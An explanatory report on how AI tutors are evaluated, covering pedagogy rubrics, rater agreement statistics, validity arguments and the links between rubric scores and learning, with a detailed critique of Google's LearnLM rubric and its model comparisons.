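# Measuring how well AI tutors teach: pedagogy rubrics, rating scales and their relation to learning

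## What a pedagogy rubric is and how to judge one

A pedagogy rubric is a fixed list of criteria by which raters judge how well a tutor teaches. Educational researchers wrote rubrics for human teachers long before there were AI tutors, which are chat programs that use large language models to help students with their work. Developers now use rubrics to compare the models behind these programs and, increasingly, to train them. Rubrics are appealing partly because raters can score a few hundred conversations in days, whereas a study of what students learn requires students, tests and often a school term.

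A small algebra error can show how a rubric works. *Modernizing Ground Truth* (Thomas, Borchers and colleagues, 2026) includes part of a real tutoring session in which a student has to combine −4u + −6u + −2u − 5u. The student answers 17u instead of −17u, and the human tutor replies, "Not quite." Suppose two AI tutors take over here. Tutor A replies that the answer is −17u because all four terms are negative. Tutor B replies that 17 is the right size and asks what sign each term has.

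The three items below come from the LearnLM rubric, which Google's raters used in *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* (2025). The scores are illustrative and use a scale from 1 ("strongly disagree") to 7 ("strongly agree").

| Item | Tutor A | Tutor B |
|---|---|---|
| The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes. | 1 | 6 |
| The tutor does not give away answers too quickly. | 2 | 7 |
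| The tutor's responses are clear and easy to follow. | 7 | 4 |

Tutor B leads Tutor A by an average of 5.7 to 3.3 because two of the three items reward a tutor for holding back. If the rubric instead had one item on discovering mistakes and two on clarity, Tutor A would lead by 5.0 to 4.7.

Each statement in the table is an item, and a construct is the quality that a group of items is meant to measure. Google puts the item on discovering mistakes under metacognition, a learner's awareness and control of their own thinking and learning. It puts the item on giving away answers under active learning, and the item on clarity under cognitive load, the demand a task makes on working memory. Raters don't observe metacognition directly. For example, they see a question about signs and infer that it will make the student check their own work.

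On an agreement scale, like the one in the table, a rater marks how strongly they agree that an item is true of one tutor. On a preference scale, the rater compares two tutors and marks a point between strong preference for one and strong preference for the other, with a neutral midpoint. Comparing the tutors cancels out the rater's general severity, since a harsh rater is harsh to both. However, a preference does not show how good either tutor is, and a rater can strongly prefer Tutor B even if both are poor.

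Raters also differ in how much they read. In reply-level rating, they judge a single tutor message. *The Missing Evaluation Axis* (2026), for instance, reports labels on eight dimensions for every feedback message sent to programming students. In conversation-level rating, they judge a whole session, as Google's raters did. Tutor B's question about signs is a good reply. But if the student answers it wrongly three times and Tutor B asks it a fourth time, each message still looks sound by itself, and only a rater who reads the whole session can see that the student is stuck.

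*The Hitchhikers Guide to Rubric Quality Understanding and Enrichment* (Aich, Qi and colleagues, 2026) sorts the faults in rubrics into nine kinds, among them subjective language, missing criteria, near-duplicates and items that bundle several demands. An item on "clear and constructive" feedback bundles two demands. Tutor A's reply is clear but hardly constructive, so neither a high nor a low score is right. To check whether an item belongs in a rubric, the paper uses the content validity ratio, a measure from the 1970s. A panel of N experts votes on whether the item is essential, and with n votes in favour the ratio is (n − N/2) / (N/2). Four votes out of five give 0.6, and two out of five give −0.2. Of 48 expert-written rubrics for professional and command-line tasks, 10 put more weight on the items that the paper's panel thought less essential. That panel consisted of language-model personas,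 so the count is only suggestive. But this fault is easy to commit, because even a plain average, such as Tutor B's 5.7, assigns weights by counting every item equally.

### Agreement between raters

Reliability is the degree to which repeated ratings, or different raters, give the same result. The plainest measure is the share of cases on which two raters agree, but raters who guess also agree now and then. Cohen's kappa corrects for this. With Po as the observed share of agreement, and Pe as the share that chance would produce given how often each rater uses each answer,

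κ = (Po − Pe) / (1 − Pe).

Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for agreement at chance level. Suppose two raters read 100 tutor replies and mark yes or no for whether the tutor avoided giving the answer away. Each says yes to 50 replies, and they agree on 90. They would agree on half by chance, so kappa is (0.90 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.80.

On a longer scale, a disagreement between a 6 and a 7 matters less than one between a 1 and a 7, so a weighted kappa penalises larger disagreements more heavily. *Will It Teach as Intended?* (2026) reports a weighted kappa of 0.806 between human and AI ratings on a four-point rubric, although the two matched exactly in only 76.7 percent of cases. Krippendorff's alpha extends the idea to any number of raters and can handle missing ratings. *Operating characteristics of agreement metrics in AI-based scoring* defines alpha as 1 − Do/De, where Do is the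 observed disagreement and De is the disagreement expected by chance.

Both statistics can fall sharply when nearly all the ratings are alike. If the two raters still agree on 90 of the 100 replies but each says yes to 95, chance agreement becomes 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.905, and kappa drops from 0.80 to −0.05. Tutor ratings often cluster at the top of the scale, which is called a ceiling effect. *The learner who does not learn* (Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz, 2026) reports an alpha of about 0 when 90 percent of ratings were 4 or 5 out of 5, and 0.27 when that share fell to 52 percent. When all the ratings are identical, the statistic cannot be computed. In *How Well Does AI-Generated Feedback Work?* (2026), every teacher answered "Yes" when asked whether feedback for advanced learners of English was comprehensible, and the agreement statistic was null.

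Statisticians have proposed substitutes for kappa. In *High Agreement and High Prevalence*, Zec, Soriani and colleagues (2017) had three evaluators classify 57 clinical trials by whether they randomised individuals or communities. Observed agreement was 0.842, but kappa was 0.042 because nearly all the trials randomised individuals. Zec and colleagues recommend a statistic called AC1, which makes a smaller allowance for chance agreement and came to 0.881 on the same data. For the two raters with 95 yeses each, AC1 would be 0.89. But those raters each faulted five replies and never the same one, so their data don't show that they can recognise a tutor that gives answers away. When nearly every reply is rated good, a low kappa usually points to a sample with too few bad replies, and using AC1 doesn't correct that.

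Raters may also disagree for good reasons. Thomas and colleagues note that one expert may see a hint as effective scaffolding (temporary support that lets a student do the next step), while another sees it as giving away the answer. Raters should agree almost perfectly on factual items, such as whether a tutor used the student's name, but a lower kappa is normal for items that require interpretation, such as whether a student is struggling productively. Thomas and colleagues object to the common practice of discussing disagreements until kappa reaches 0.80, because the discussion can erase a real ambiguity in the construct and the published figure won't show it.

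### From a score to a claim

Perfect agreement between annotators would not show whether Tutor B teaches better. In an example from Thomas and colleagues, annotators who define engagement as raising hands can agree on every case and still miss every student who is quietly engaged. Their labels are reliable but lack validity, the degree to which evidence supports the meaning and use that people give to a score. Shepard (2016) stresses that the American standards for educational testing treat meaning and use as one idea. A rubric can therefore be valid for one use, such as catching tutors that hand out answers, and invalid for another, such as predicting exam results.

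*Validating the Interpretations and Uses of Test Scores* (Kane, 2013) treats validation as an argument, in which the evaluator states the steps that lead from a score to a decision and then tests each one. The argument for Tutor B's score of 5.7 has four steps.

- Scoring: the raters applied the items properly to what Tutor B wrote.
- Generalisation: other raters, students and algebra problems would produce a similar score.
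- Extrapolation: tutors with high scores also do well at what the rubric stands for outside the rating session.
- Decision: a school that picks its tutor by this score serves its students better than one that does not.

Kappa and alpha provide evidence about scoring and part of generalisation, but not about extrapolation, which is the subject of most of the dispute about AI tutors.

Much confusion comes from treating four different claims as one. The first is that raters agree, which means only that their scores are consistent. The second is that experts approve of a tutor. This is a claim about professional opinion, and it needs qualified raters who do not know which product they are rating. The third, which is narrower, is that a tutor follows a theory of learning. It requires rubric items that express the theory, and it can be true even if the theory is wrong. For example, Tutor B acts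 on the idea that students learn more from errors they find themselves, and a rater can confirm that it does so without knowing whether the idea holds for sign errors. The fourth is that students learn more, which only evidence from students can establish. *MMTutorBench* (2025) shows how easily these claims are confused. It reports a correlation of 0.725 between automated rubric scores and expert scores as "confirming its validity". The correlation supports using the automated scores in place of expert ones, but it does not show whether high-scoring tutors teach more mathematics.

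Rubric scores are vulnerable to the halo effect, in which a rater who likes a tutor's warm tone may mark it up on every item, including those on structure and accuracy. Scores for separate qualities then rise and fall together, so a developer's five subscores may all reflect one general impression. Researchers often report Cronbach's alpha, which measures how closely the items in a set move together, as a sign that the set captures one coherent construct, but a halo effect also raises it. In *Towards an Evaluation Methodology for AI in Second Language Education* (2026), the ratings for "Giving feedback" had a Cronbach's alpha of 0.76 but a Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, of −0.01. The paper interprets this to mean that the tasks measure one construct and the raters hold different standards. The same pattern would appear if each rater formed their own overall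 impression and marked every item to match it.

### Evidence that students learn

Evidence about a tutor can come from what the tutor says, how the student behaves during the session, or what the student can later do alone. The table applies the main kinds of evidence to the sign error, and the lower rows are closer to lasting learning.

| Evidence | What it would look like | What it leaves open |
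|---|---|---|
| Rubric score | Experts give Tutor B's question a 6 | Whether the student learned anything |
| LLM judge | A language model applies the rubric and gives a 6 | Whether experts would agree |
| Simulated student | A language model in the student's role corrects 17u to −17u | Whether real students respond alike |
| Success with help | A real student reaches −17u with the tutor present | Whether the student can do it alone |
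| Unaided post-test | The student combines −3x − 8x − x without help | Whether the skill lasts |
| Delayed or transfer test | Weeks later, or in an unfamiliar kind of problem, the student still gets the signs right | How far the skill extends beyond that test |

An LLM judge reads the same words as a human rater, so its score can be trusted only as far as it agrees with qualified people. Simulated students also react to the teaching, but their reactions may be unrealistic. *Do LLM Tutors Actually Teach?* (Adak, Hazra and colleagues, 2026) lists among the hazards fake confusion and simulated learners who reveal knowledge they are not supposed to have. Both problems make the tutor look better than it is.

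Students' scores while they have a tutor's help can mislead us about how much they are learning, even though the scores come from real students' answers. *Validity, Reliability, and Transparency in Artificial Intelligence Regulation* (2026) describes a field experiment by Bastani and colleagues with nearly a thousand high-school mathematics students. Students with access to an ordinary GPT-4 chat window scored higher during practice, but once the researchers withdrew it, they did worse than students who had never had it. A version with tutoring safeguards largely removed the harm.

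Few studies of LLM tutoring provide strong evidence about learning. Adak and colleagues coded 88 studies by the strongest claim about learners that each could support. Seventy-six supported at least a claim about rated pedagogical quality, 10 measured human learning, and one tested transfer or delayed retention. Many of the 88 did not aim to show learning, and a careful rating study can be better work than a careless experiment. Still, most of what researchers know about these tutors is how raters judge them.

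A learning gain is the rise in score from a test before tutoring to an unaided test after it. *AI-Driven Assessment of Human Tutors* (2026) studied 72 human tutors in training as the learners, and the mean score for one lesson rose from 0.76 to 0.87 out of 1. The paper reports this as a gain of 14.2 percent, relative to the starting score. The same rise is 11 points on a 100-point scale, or about 0.38 of the pre-test standard deviation of 0.29, so readers need to know which unit a study uses. Learners who start near the maximum score also have little room to improve. On three lessons where the trainees began between 0.92 and 0.98, the gains were only 1.4 to 2.1 percent.

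Students' test scores can rise for reasons other than the tutoring, such as having seen the test format before or having covered the topic in class that week. A randomised trial assigns students to groups by chance, so that these influences are equal, on average, across groups. *StudentBench* (2026), for example, compares AI tutoring with human tutoring and no tutoring, and keeps the post-test hidden from the AI tutors so that they cannot teach to it.

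Trials use different tests, so researchers divide the difference between the groups' average scores by the standard deviation (SD) of the scores. If tutored students average 64, the control group averages 60, and the SD is 20, the effect is 0.2 SD. With normally distributed scores, the average tutored student would be at about the 58th percentile of the control group. In a selective school where scores vary less, with an SD of 10, the same four-point difference would be an effect of 0.4 SD.

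### How measurement error shrinks a correlation

With rubric scores and learning gains both in hand, the obvious test is to correlate them. The result will almost always be too low. Random error in a rubric score has nothing to do with random error in a test, so it adds nothing to the way the two measures vary together. It does widen the spread of each, and a correlation is the shared variation divided by those spreads. In a formula that goes back to the psychologist Charles Spearman in 1904,

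observed correlation = true correlation × √(reliability of the rubric score × reliability of the learning gain).

If a rubric score has a reliability of 0.6, a learning gain has a reliability of 0.4, and the true correlation between them is 0.5, the observed correlation is 0.5 × √(0.6 × 0.4), or about 0.24. The rubric then appears to account for 6 percent of the variation in learning, when the true figure is 25 percent.

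These reliabilities are plausible. Averaging three raters whose individual reliability is 0.33 gives a score with a reliability of 0.6. Learning gains are less reliable than the test scores used to calculate them, because subtraction removes much of what the two tests share but keeps the errors of both. If two tests have equal spreads, reliabilities of 0.8 and a correlation of 0.67, the gain has a reliability of 0.4.

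A weak correlation is therefore poor evidence that a rubric is worthless, but it isn't evidence that the rubric works either. With 30 cases, an observed correlation of 0.24 has a 95 percent confidence interval from about −0.13 to 0.55, and dividing by 0.49 to undo the shrinkage also widens the interval. The correction assumes that errors are random. A halo effect shared by all the raters violates that assumption because it raises their agreement without making the score a better measure of learning.

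Correlations between ratings and learning gains across conversations can also mislead, because able students may both get better replies from any tutor and learn more. Randomly assigning students to tutors and comparing each tutor's average rating with its students' average gain avoids this problem. However, the sample size is then the number of tutors, so the correlation is very uncertain when there are only a few.

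## From teaching principles to rubric items: Google's LearnLM rubric

The items on mistakes, answers and clarity that separated Tutor A from Tutor B belong to a list of 25 that Google wrote to test its own models. LearnLM is Google's name for its work to make its Gemini language models better at teaching. In *Towards Responsible Development of Generative AI for Education*, Jurenka, Kunesch and colleagues (2024) found no accepted measure of good tutoring to adopt, and no standard list of good practices in learning science. One review they cite drew thirty separate instructional principles from only nine sources, and the right choice among them depends on the subject, the level and what the learner already knows. Google therefore had to decide for itself what counted as good tutoring, and it has published three versions of the resulting rubric.

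### From workshops to five principles

Google held two workshops in the UK, one with 60 learners, mostly university students, and one with 34 educators, mostly high-school teachers of science and mathematics. Learners described cognitive overload and losing motivation when material seemed irrelevant. Educators complained of "wall-of-text" replies from chatbots and worried about cheating. Google also enrolled three adults in an online Python course and had researchers pose as an AI tutor in a chat window. The adults wanted short messages, small steps and frequent checks of what they knew. They did not want the tutor to give too much away, because they took pride in doing things themselves.

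Six teachers and academics gave similar advice in interviews: don't give solutions too early, ask questions to find out what the learner understands, and check in when someone is struggling. A joint project with Daniel Shiffman, who teaches programming at New York University and on YouTube, also led to the rule that a tutor should help learners discover their own answers. All these people agreed about what they value in a tutor, but their agreement isn't evidence about how students learn. The three Python learners were also already interested in coding, so they were probably more willing than most people to work an answer out.

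Google drew five principles from these sessions and a review of research. A tutor should encourage active learning, manage cognitive load, deepen metacognition, stimulate curiosity, and adapt to the learner's goals and needs. Teachers then helped turn each principle into behaviour that a rater could look for in a transcript.

Jurenka and colleagues built seven benchmarks on this basis, because no single method was cheap, fast and valid. Conversations with real learners are the most valid, but real learners are hard to recruit, and testing a weak tutor on them is hard to justify. People paid to role-play students are easier to find but are not really trying to learn. The benchmarks include learners' ratings after a session, experts' ratings of single replies and of whole conversations, side-by-side comparisons, and scores from a language model.

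Google's benchmarks measure the same principle in different ways. For cognitive load, the language model checks whether the tutor stays on topic. Experts who rate single replies judge whether the tutor explains concepts clearly, and experts who rate whole conversations answer eight items on topics such as order, repetition and irrelevant information. Google varied the wording partly to see whether different measures of one principle agree. But a tutor can stay on topic and still explain badly, so if two of these measures disagreed, it would be hard to tell which one had failed to measure cognitive load.

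The conversation-level list became Google's main rubric. The second report, *LearnLM*, revised it in December 2024, and *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* used a shorter version in 2025.

| Group of items | First 2024 report | December 2024 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cognitive load | 8 | 9 | 9 |
| Active learning | 4 | 4 | 4 |
| Metacognition | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Curiosity (at first "Motivation") | 3 | 3 | 3 |
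| Adaptation to the learner | 5 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy and overall quality | 4 | 4 | 0 |
| Total | 27 | 29 | 25 |

The December revision added an item on the length of replies and split one on feedback into two. In 2025 Google removed the last group, which covered inaccuracies, expressions of uncertainty, refusals to answer and a comparison with a very good human tutor. The 25 remaining items have the same wording as in December, and none of them covers whether what the tutor teaches is true. Google tested some related skills separately, such as spotting mistakes in mathematics, but a tutor could score high on the rubric while teaching a wrong rule for adding negative numbers, as long as it did so clearly and encouragingly.

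### What the items capture of each principle

Advocates of active learning argue that people learn more by discussing, practising and creating than by passively absorbing information. In support, Jurenka and colleagues cite, among other works, the ICAP framework, which Michelene Chi and Ruth Wylie published in 2014. It ranks learners' activities from passively receiving information, to manipulating it, to producing something new from it, to doing so in dialogue with someone else. Two of the rubric's four items on active learning are "The tutor asks questions to encourage the student to think" and "The tutor does not give away answers too quickly."

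ICAP classifies what learners do, whereas the items describe what the tutor offers them. When Tutor B asks what sign each term has, it earns the same credit whether the student reasons out the answer or guesses "minus". The items also do not distinguish between a question that needs a one-word answer and one that needs an explanation, although the student's activity would rank differently under ICAP.

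For cognitive load, Google relies on Richard Mayer's work on multimedia learning. The tutor should present material in more than one modality, such as words and pictures, structure it well and divide it into manageable chunks. The nine items include "The tutor avoids irrelevant information" and "The tutor's responses are an appropriate length for the student." The second addresses the educators' complaint about walls of text. No item covers pictures or sound, perhaps because Google's first tutor worked only in text. Only the item on length mentions the student, and the others describe the text. But cognitive load also depends on the reader, and a four-line explanation that overwhelms one student may be too slow for another.

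Google argues that metacognition lets learners use a skill outside the context in which they learned it. *Curiosity and Metacognition*, a research review by Desvaux, Abdelghani and colleagues (2026), distinguishes what people know about their own strengths and strategies from the monitoring they do while they work, such as noticing that they have not understood something. The item "The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes" fits this account well. The other three metacognition items concern giving clear feedback, acknowledging correct answers and communicating a plan for the conversation.

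In those three items, though, the tutor does the metacognitive work of judging the answer, confirming what is right and deciding what comes next. Good feedback can help students judge their own work better, but a student who is told after every step whether it is right may have little reason to try. No item covers whether the tutor asks students how sure they are, has them check an answer before it comments, or lets them choose a strategy. A tutor could score well on most of the metacognition items even if the student never examines their own work.

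The rubric uses little of the large research literature on curiosity. Desvaux and colleagues describe the theory that curiosity comes from a gap between what people know and what they want to know. In one experiment they cite, people were least curious when they had no idea of an answer or were too confident of it. On this view, a tutor stimulates curiosity by choosing a problem that is slightly out of reach. The corresponding rubric item is only "The tutor tries to stimulate the student's interest and curiosity." The other two items in the group, on frustration and an encouraging tone, have more to do with motivation in general, and the group was originally called "motivation".

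Jurenka and colleagues also cite a meta-analysis of how choice affects motivation, but no item in their rubric covers choice. A later Google rubric, in *Towards an AI-Augmented Textbook* (2025), does cover it. The top level for motivation and curiosity requires a challenge that is neither boring nor frustrating, and clearly marked choices of depth, pace, order and focus. These give raters something more definite to look for than an attempt to stimulate interest. When experts rated single replies from Google's first tutor, their agreement on whether a reply inspired interest had a Krippendorff's alpha of only 0.07, compared with 0.66 for whether it promoted engagement. A vague criterion could plausibly explain the low agreement on interest, although near-uniform ratings can also lower alpha.

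Google defines adaptation as assessing the learner's current state and goals and making a plan to bridge the gap. Jurenka and colleagues cite only the US Department of Education's 2017 technology plan, a policy document, for this. Two of the five items are "The tutor effectively adapts its approach to help the student when they are stuck" and "The tutor does not withhold information unproductively." These items describe the result of good diagnosis but leave out the diagnosis. The rubric for single replies included an item on whether the tutor identifies the student's goal or prior knowledge, but the list of 25 items has no equivalent, so a tutor that happens to pitch its first explanation at the right level can score as well as one that found out what the student knew.

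### How the wording moved from results to attempts

*LearnLM* says the December 2024 revision was meant to make the items simpler and clearer and to split several that each combined two demands. Some of the changes also altered what the items measure.

| First 2024 wording | Wording since December 2024 |
|---|---|
| The tutor makes the student think by asking questions where appropriate | The tutor asks questions to encourage the student to think. |
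| The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes, where appropriate | The tutor guides the student to discover their own mistakes. |
| The tutor takes steps to stimulate the student's interest and curiosity | The tutor tries to stimulate the student's interest and curiosity. |
| The tutor doesn't ask the student too many questions, unproductively withholding information | The tutor does not withhold information unproductively. |

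The original item on questions required the tutor to make the student think. The revised item only requires the tutor to ask questions that encourage thinking. This is easier to rate, because a reviewer can see the questions in a transcript but not whether they made the student think. However, a tutor can now earn full marks on this item even if its questions never do.

The current version also omits "where appropriate" from the items on questions and mistakes, although the item on proactive guidance has a similar phrase. With that wording, reviewers could mark down a tutor for asking a good question at a bad moment. The omission in the last row may matter more. The first version included an explicit warning against asking too many questions, but reviewers using the current version must infer that constant questioning can be a way of withholding information.

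### When an item does not apply

Reviewers can mark an item "not applicable", so that a tutor does not get a low score for failing to comfort a student who was not upset. They must give a reason: the behaviour would not make sense in the conversation, the tutor had no opportunity for it, or something else, which they describe. This requirement discourages reviewers from skipping difficult items.

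It also leaves some important items with much less data. In the first 2024 comparison of two tutors, most items had more than 100 usable pairs of conversations, but the item on helping a student who is stuck had 51, the one on discovering mistakes had 44 and the one on frustration had 38. The rubric therefore provides the least evidence about the situations in which a student most needs a good tutor.

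A tutor's own behaviour can also make an item inapplicable. Suppose a tutor states the answer in its first message, so the student never makes a mistake. One reviewer gives the tutor a 1 for guiding the student to discover mistakes, while another marks the item "not applicable" because there was no opportunity. Both give the other three metacognition items 5, 5 and 6. If the score is a plain average of the items that apply, the tutor gets 4.25 from the first reviewer and 5.33 from the second. The required reason doesn't resolve this, because "no opportunity" applies whether the student simply made no mistakes or the tutor prevented them.

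Experts who rated single replies in 2024 used a better procedure. For each of nine behaviours, they first decided whether the tutor should show it at that point in the conversation, and then whether it did. Reviewers of whole conversations can't easily do the same, because a behaviour such as asking a question may be needed in the third message and unhelpful in the tenth.

### One question, several items

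The 25 items overlap, so they don't provide 25 independent pieces of evidence. When Tutor B asks about the signs, that one question meets all four items under active learning: it provides an opportunity for engagement, encourages thinking, promotes active engagement with the material and avoids giving away the answer. It also helps with the item on discovering mistakes. In the first 2024 comparison, the tutors differed by a statistically significant amount on only two items, asking questions and giving the student openings to engage, which largely describe the same behaviour.

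Some overlap between items is useful because several similar items average out a reviewer's slips. It becomes a problem when readers treat a tutor's lead on four overlapping items as four separate strengths. *Geist in the Machine* (2026) reports this problem in a different rubric, written with a language model's help, whose 14 tutor dimensions measured fewer than 14 independent qualities. One dimension was the learner's growth, which the judge could not score because it was not shown the learner's next message. Google's reviewers see the whole conversation, but their items still concern the tutor's side of it.

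Google reports a separate score for each principle, which reduces the effect of uneven numbers of items. In a plain average of all 25 items, cognitive load would make up 36 percent of the score and curiosity 12 percent, though the research behind the principles doesn't suggest that cognitive load matters three times as much.

### A novice who needs an explanation

The rubric items conflict when a student knows too little to answer the tutor's questions. Suppose a student is given −4u − 6u and has never learned how to add negative numbers. One tutor asks what the student notices about the two terms, then which way to move on a number line, then what sign the answer should have, and each time the student replies that they don't know. Another tutor explains the rule, works through −2u − 3u as an example, and then asks the student to try the original problem.

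The scores below are illustrative, from a reviewer who recognises that the student is lost.

| Item | Only asks questions | Explains, then asks |
|---|---|---|
| **Active learning** | | |
| Provides opportunities for engagement | 7 | 5 |
| Asks questions to encourage the student to think | 7 | 4 |
| Does not give away answers too quickly | 7 | 5 |
| Promotes active engagement with the material | 5 | 5 |
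| **Adaptation** | | |
| Explanations are appropriate for the student's level | 2 | 6 |
| Adapts its approach when the student is stuck | 1 | 6 |
| Adapts to the student's needs overall | 2 | 6 |
| Proactively guides the conversation when appropriate | 5 | 6 |
| Does not withhold information unproductively | 1 | 7 |

The tutor that only asks questions scores 6.5 on active learning, against the other tutor's 4.75. It scores lower on adaptation, 2.2 against 6.2, and lower on average over all nine items, 4.1 against 5.6. The rubric ranks the tutors sensibly here, and the separate scores show what is wrong with the questioning tutor. However, a reviewer might mark the item on explanations as not applicable because that tutor gave none. Its average would then rise from 4.1 to 4.4, which would reward it for not explaining anything.

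The ranking depends on the reviewer noticing that the student is lost. If another reviewer is impressed by the steady questioning and gives that tutor 5, 4, 5, 6 and 5 on the adaptation items, its average becomes 5.7, slightly ahead of the tutor that explained. Reviewers can score the active learning items by looking for questions, but for the adaptation items they must judge what this student needed. They can read the scenario, which often describes the student's background. But the role-player may be an expert in the subject, and Jurenka and colleagues note that experts may not ask the naive questions a beginner would. If a role-player finds the number-line hint easy to follow, the transcript will contain little sign that a real novice would be stuck.

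Questions can help novices more than explanations alone. *Turning Errors into Successes* (2026) reports an experiment with learners who had little prior knowledge. Those who worked with a Socratic tutor, which leads students through a problem by asking questions, later did better on the skills they had practised than those who received only explanations, but no better on related skills. Adding an explanation of the student's particular error to a generic explanation produced no detectable benefit. The paper suggests that novices may gain more from how a tutor scaffolds the problem than from how it explains errors. The questioning tutor in the table fails because the student can't use any of its questions and it does nothing to make them easier. The rubric's active learning items come close to counting questions, which is a poor way to judge whether the student can use them.

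### Does the rubric favour one style of teaching?

*Discerning minds or generic tutors?* (2025) criticises most Socratic tutoring systems for concentrating on questioning and neglecting guidance that responds to the learner, and it finds a similar gap in existing evaluations. The criticism applies to part of Google's rubric. All four active learning items favour a tutor that prompts the student and holds back, regardless of what the student knows, and none rewards explaining at the right moment.

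In the first 2024 report, a later version of Google's tutor scored worse than an earlier one on not giving answers away too quickly, but better on not asking too many questions. Jurenka and colleagues describe the two items as naturally opposed. They had pushed the tutor in this direction after hearing that earlier versions asked needless questions, which slowed learners down and frustrated them. A higher score on not giving answers away too quickly would not have meant a better tutor. One expert playing a student still made a similar complaint about the December model, calling it "too reticent to help by giving answers".

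The designers' best defence is that the rubric includes five items on adaptation, and a tutor should score lower on these if it questions a student who can't answer. This is sound as long as readers look at the adaptation score separately and reviewers can tell what the student needed. The designers also called the rubric a first attempt and promised to revise it. The revision is less reassuring because, although it made the items easier to rate, it removed the warning about too many questions and the condition that questions be appropriate, which had addressed this objection most directly.

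*LearnLM* goes further and abandons a single definition of good teaching. It calls the ideal behaviour of an AI tutor "prohibitively difficult to define" across so many ages, subjects and cultures, and leaves teachers and developers to specify what they want in written instructions to the model. Google's *Evidence-Based Exemplar*, a short statement on LearnLM, also aims for a model that can adapt to different tutoring frameworks, but still measures it against the same five principles. Reviewers in the December study judged which tutor followed its instructions better, but they also applied the same rubric to all 49 scenarios. Items that favour holding back are appropriate in a homework scenario where the teacher has forbidden the tutor to give solutions, but they are harder to justify for a student who is studying alone and wants a concept explained.

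Questioning may also work less well for an AI tutor than for a human one. *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* points out that Socratic questioning depends partly on trust and respect between teacher and student, and that learners see their relationship with an AI system as more transactional. They may demand the answer or leave. The December study could hardly show this, because its role-players had to continue for at least ten messages, counting both sides. A reviewer might therefore admire a series of questions that many real students would have abandoned after the second.

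Other researchers have tried to include the student's situation in the scoring. *PEARL* (2026), which describes a method for training Socratic tutors, uses similar dimensions, including cognitive load, metacognition and adaptive teaching, but makes the evaluation depend on the student's cognitive state. The adaptivity index of Dominguez Figaredo and Fernández De la Cruz scores how well a reply fits a given learning situation. Under such methods, the same question could earn a high score for a student who is close to the answer and a low one for a student who is lost. But the evaluator must know the student's state. This is easy when a researcher has written the student's part, and much harder when a real student types "I don't know", which may mean anything from confusion to boredom.

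## Seven-point agreement and preference scales: the LearnLM comparisons

Google has used its rubric in two large comparisons of its models with competitors' models. *LearnLM* describes the first, from December 2024, and *Evaluating Gemini in an Arena for Learning* the second, from May 2025. In both, educators who read transcripts of tutoring sessions preferred Google's model to every rival, but the educators who had played the students in those sessions were less sure that it was better.

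### How Google ran the comparisons

For the December study, Google asked education companies, schools and its own product teams how they wanted to use AI tutors, and its staff turned the answers into 49 scenarios on subjects from algebra to *Hamlet*. Each scenario includes the student's goal, personality and opening message, a plan for the conversation, and instructions to the tutor from a teacher or company. In one, a student on an introductory Python course has written a program that miscounts vowels and wants a quick fix. The instructions are to be brief and to guide the student without giving the solution, and they include two threats to fire the tutor if it disobeys.

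In the second stage, educators with advanced degrees and at least two years' experience as tutors played the students. Each picked a scenario and worked through it with two tutors, one after the other, in random order and without knowing which models they were. Both tutors received the same instructions and opening message, but the conversations could diverge after that. Chatbot Arena, a popular website for comparing language models, instead sends every message from the user to both models. That works badly for tutoring, because a student would reply differently to a tutor who gave an answer than to one who asked a question.

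In the third stage, other educators reviewed the transcripts. Each reviewer read one conversation and filled in the rubric, did the same for the second conversation, and then compared the two tutors. The reviewers also rated the role-playing. Based on their average ratings, the role-player followed the scenario in 93.4 percent of transcripts.

The May study, which Google calls an arena, kept this design and used newer models.

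| | December 2024 | May 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Google's model | LearnLM | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
| Compared with | GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro | GPT-4o, ChatGPT-4o, OpenAI o3, Claude 3.7 Sonnet |
| Scenarios | 49 | 49 |
| Role-players | 168 or 186 | 189 |
| Conversations | 2,360 | 2,666 |
| Reviewers | 228 or 248 | 206 |
| Assessments by reviewers | 10,192 | 4,306 |

*LearnLM* gives different headcounts in different places. It also seems to count each questionnaire as a separate assessment, since about three reviewers for each of 1,180 pairs would produce only about 3,500 reviews. The May figure counts reviews of match-ups, which are pairs of conversations by one role-player. An average of 3.2 reviewers read each of the 1,333 match-ups.

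In May, Google accessed all the models through their APIs, without any tutoring features built into the companies' apps. The results therefore describe how the underlying models behaved under the instructions in Google's scenarios, and the products may have behaved differently for students. ChatGPT-4o was the version then running in the ChatGPT app, while GPT-4o was a fixed version from August 2024.

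Newer models have since replaced all of these. Google Cloud still cites the May result on its page about LearnLM, and Google appears not to have published a later run. Google's more recent evidence is a randomised trial with 1,763 students, described in *Measuring the impact of learning with AI in Sierra Leone and beyond* (Ghahramani, 2026). The old rankings don't help anyone choose a tutor today, but turning ratings into rankings would raise the same problems with any models.

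### One scale for two kinds of question

In both studies, reviewers use a scale from −3 to +3 to rate their agreement with rubric items and their preference between two tutors.

| Score | Agreement with an item | Preference between two tutors |
|---|---|---|
| +3 | Strongly agree | Google's tutor was much better |
| +2 | Agree | Google's tutor was better |
| +1 | Somewhat agree | Google's tutor was slightly better |
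| 0 | Neither agree nor disagree | Both were about the same |
| −1 | Somewhat disagree | The other tutor was slightly better |
| −2 | Disagree | The other tutor was better |
| −3 | Strongly disagree | The other tutor was much better |

The agreement scale runs from −3 to +3, which is the familiar 1-to-7 scale with 4 subtracted. Harsh and lenient reviewers use it differently, and its maximum can also hide differences between tutors. If a reviewer gives one tutor +3 for asking good questions and then finds that the next tutor asks better ones, the reviewer can't give the second tutor a higher score.

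A preference scale avoids both problems but doesn't show how good the tutors are. One role-player in May preferred Gemini because the other tutor had added "complete nonsense" to a list, but also said, "Both were pretty bad." On the preference scale, this rating counts in Gemini's favour, just as a win over an excellent tutor would.

Zero is ambiguous on both scales. A reviewer who marks "neither agree nor disagree" on whether a tutor adapts to the student may think that it adapted moderately well throughout, that it adapted well early on and badly later, or that the transcript doesn't give enough evidence to tell. On the preference scale, "about the same" can mean that both tutors were good, that both were poor, or that their different strengths balanced out. A developer would respond differently to each of these.

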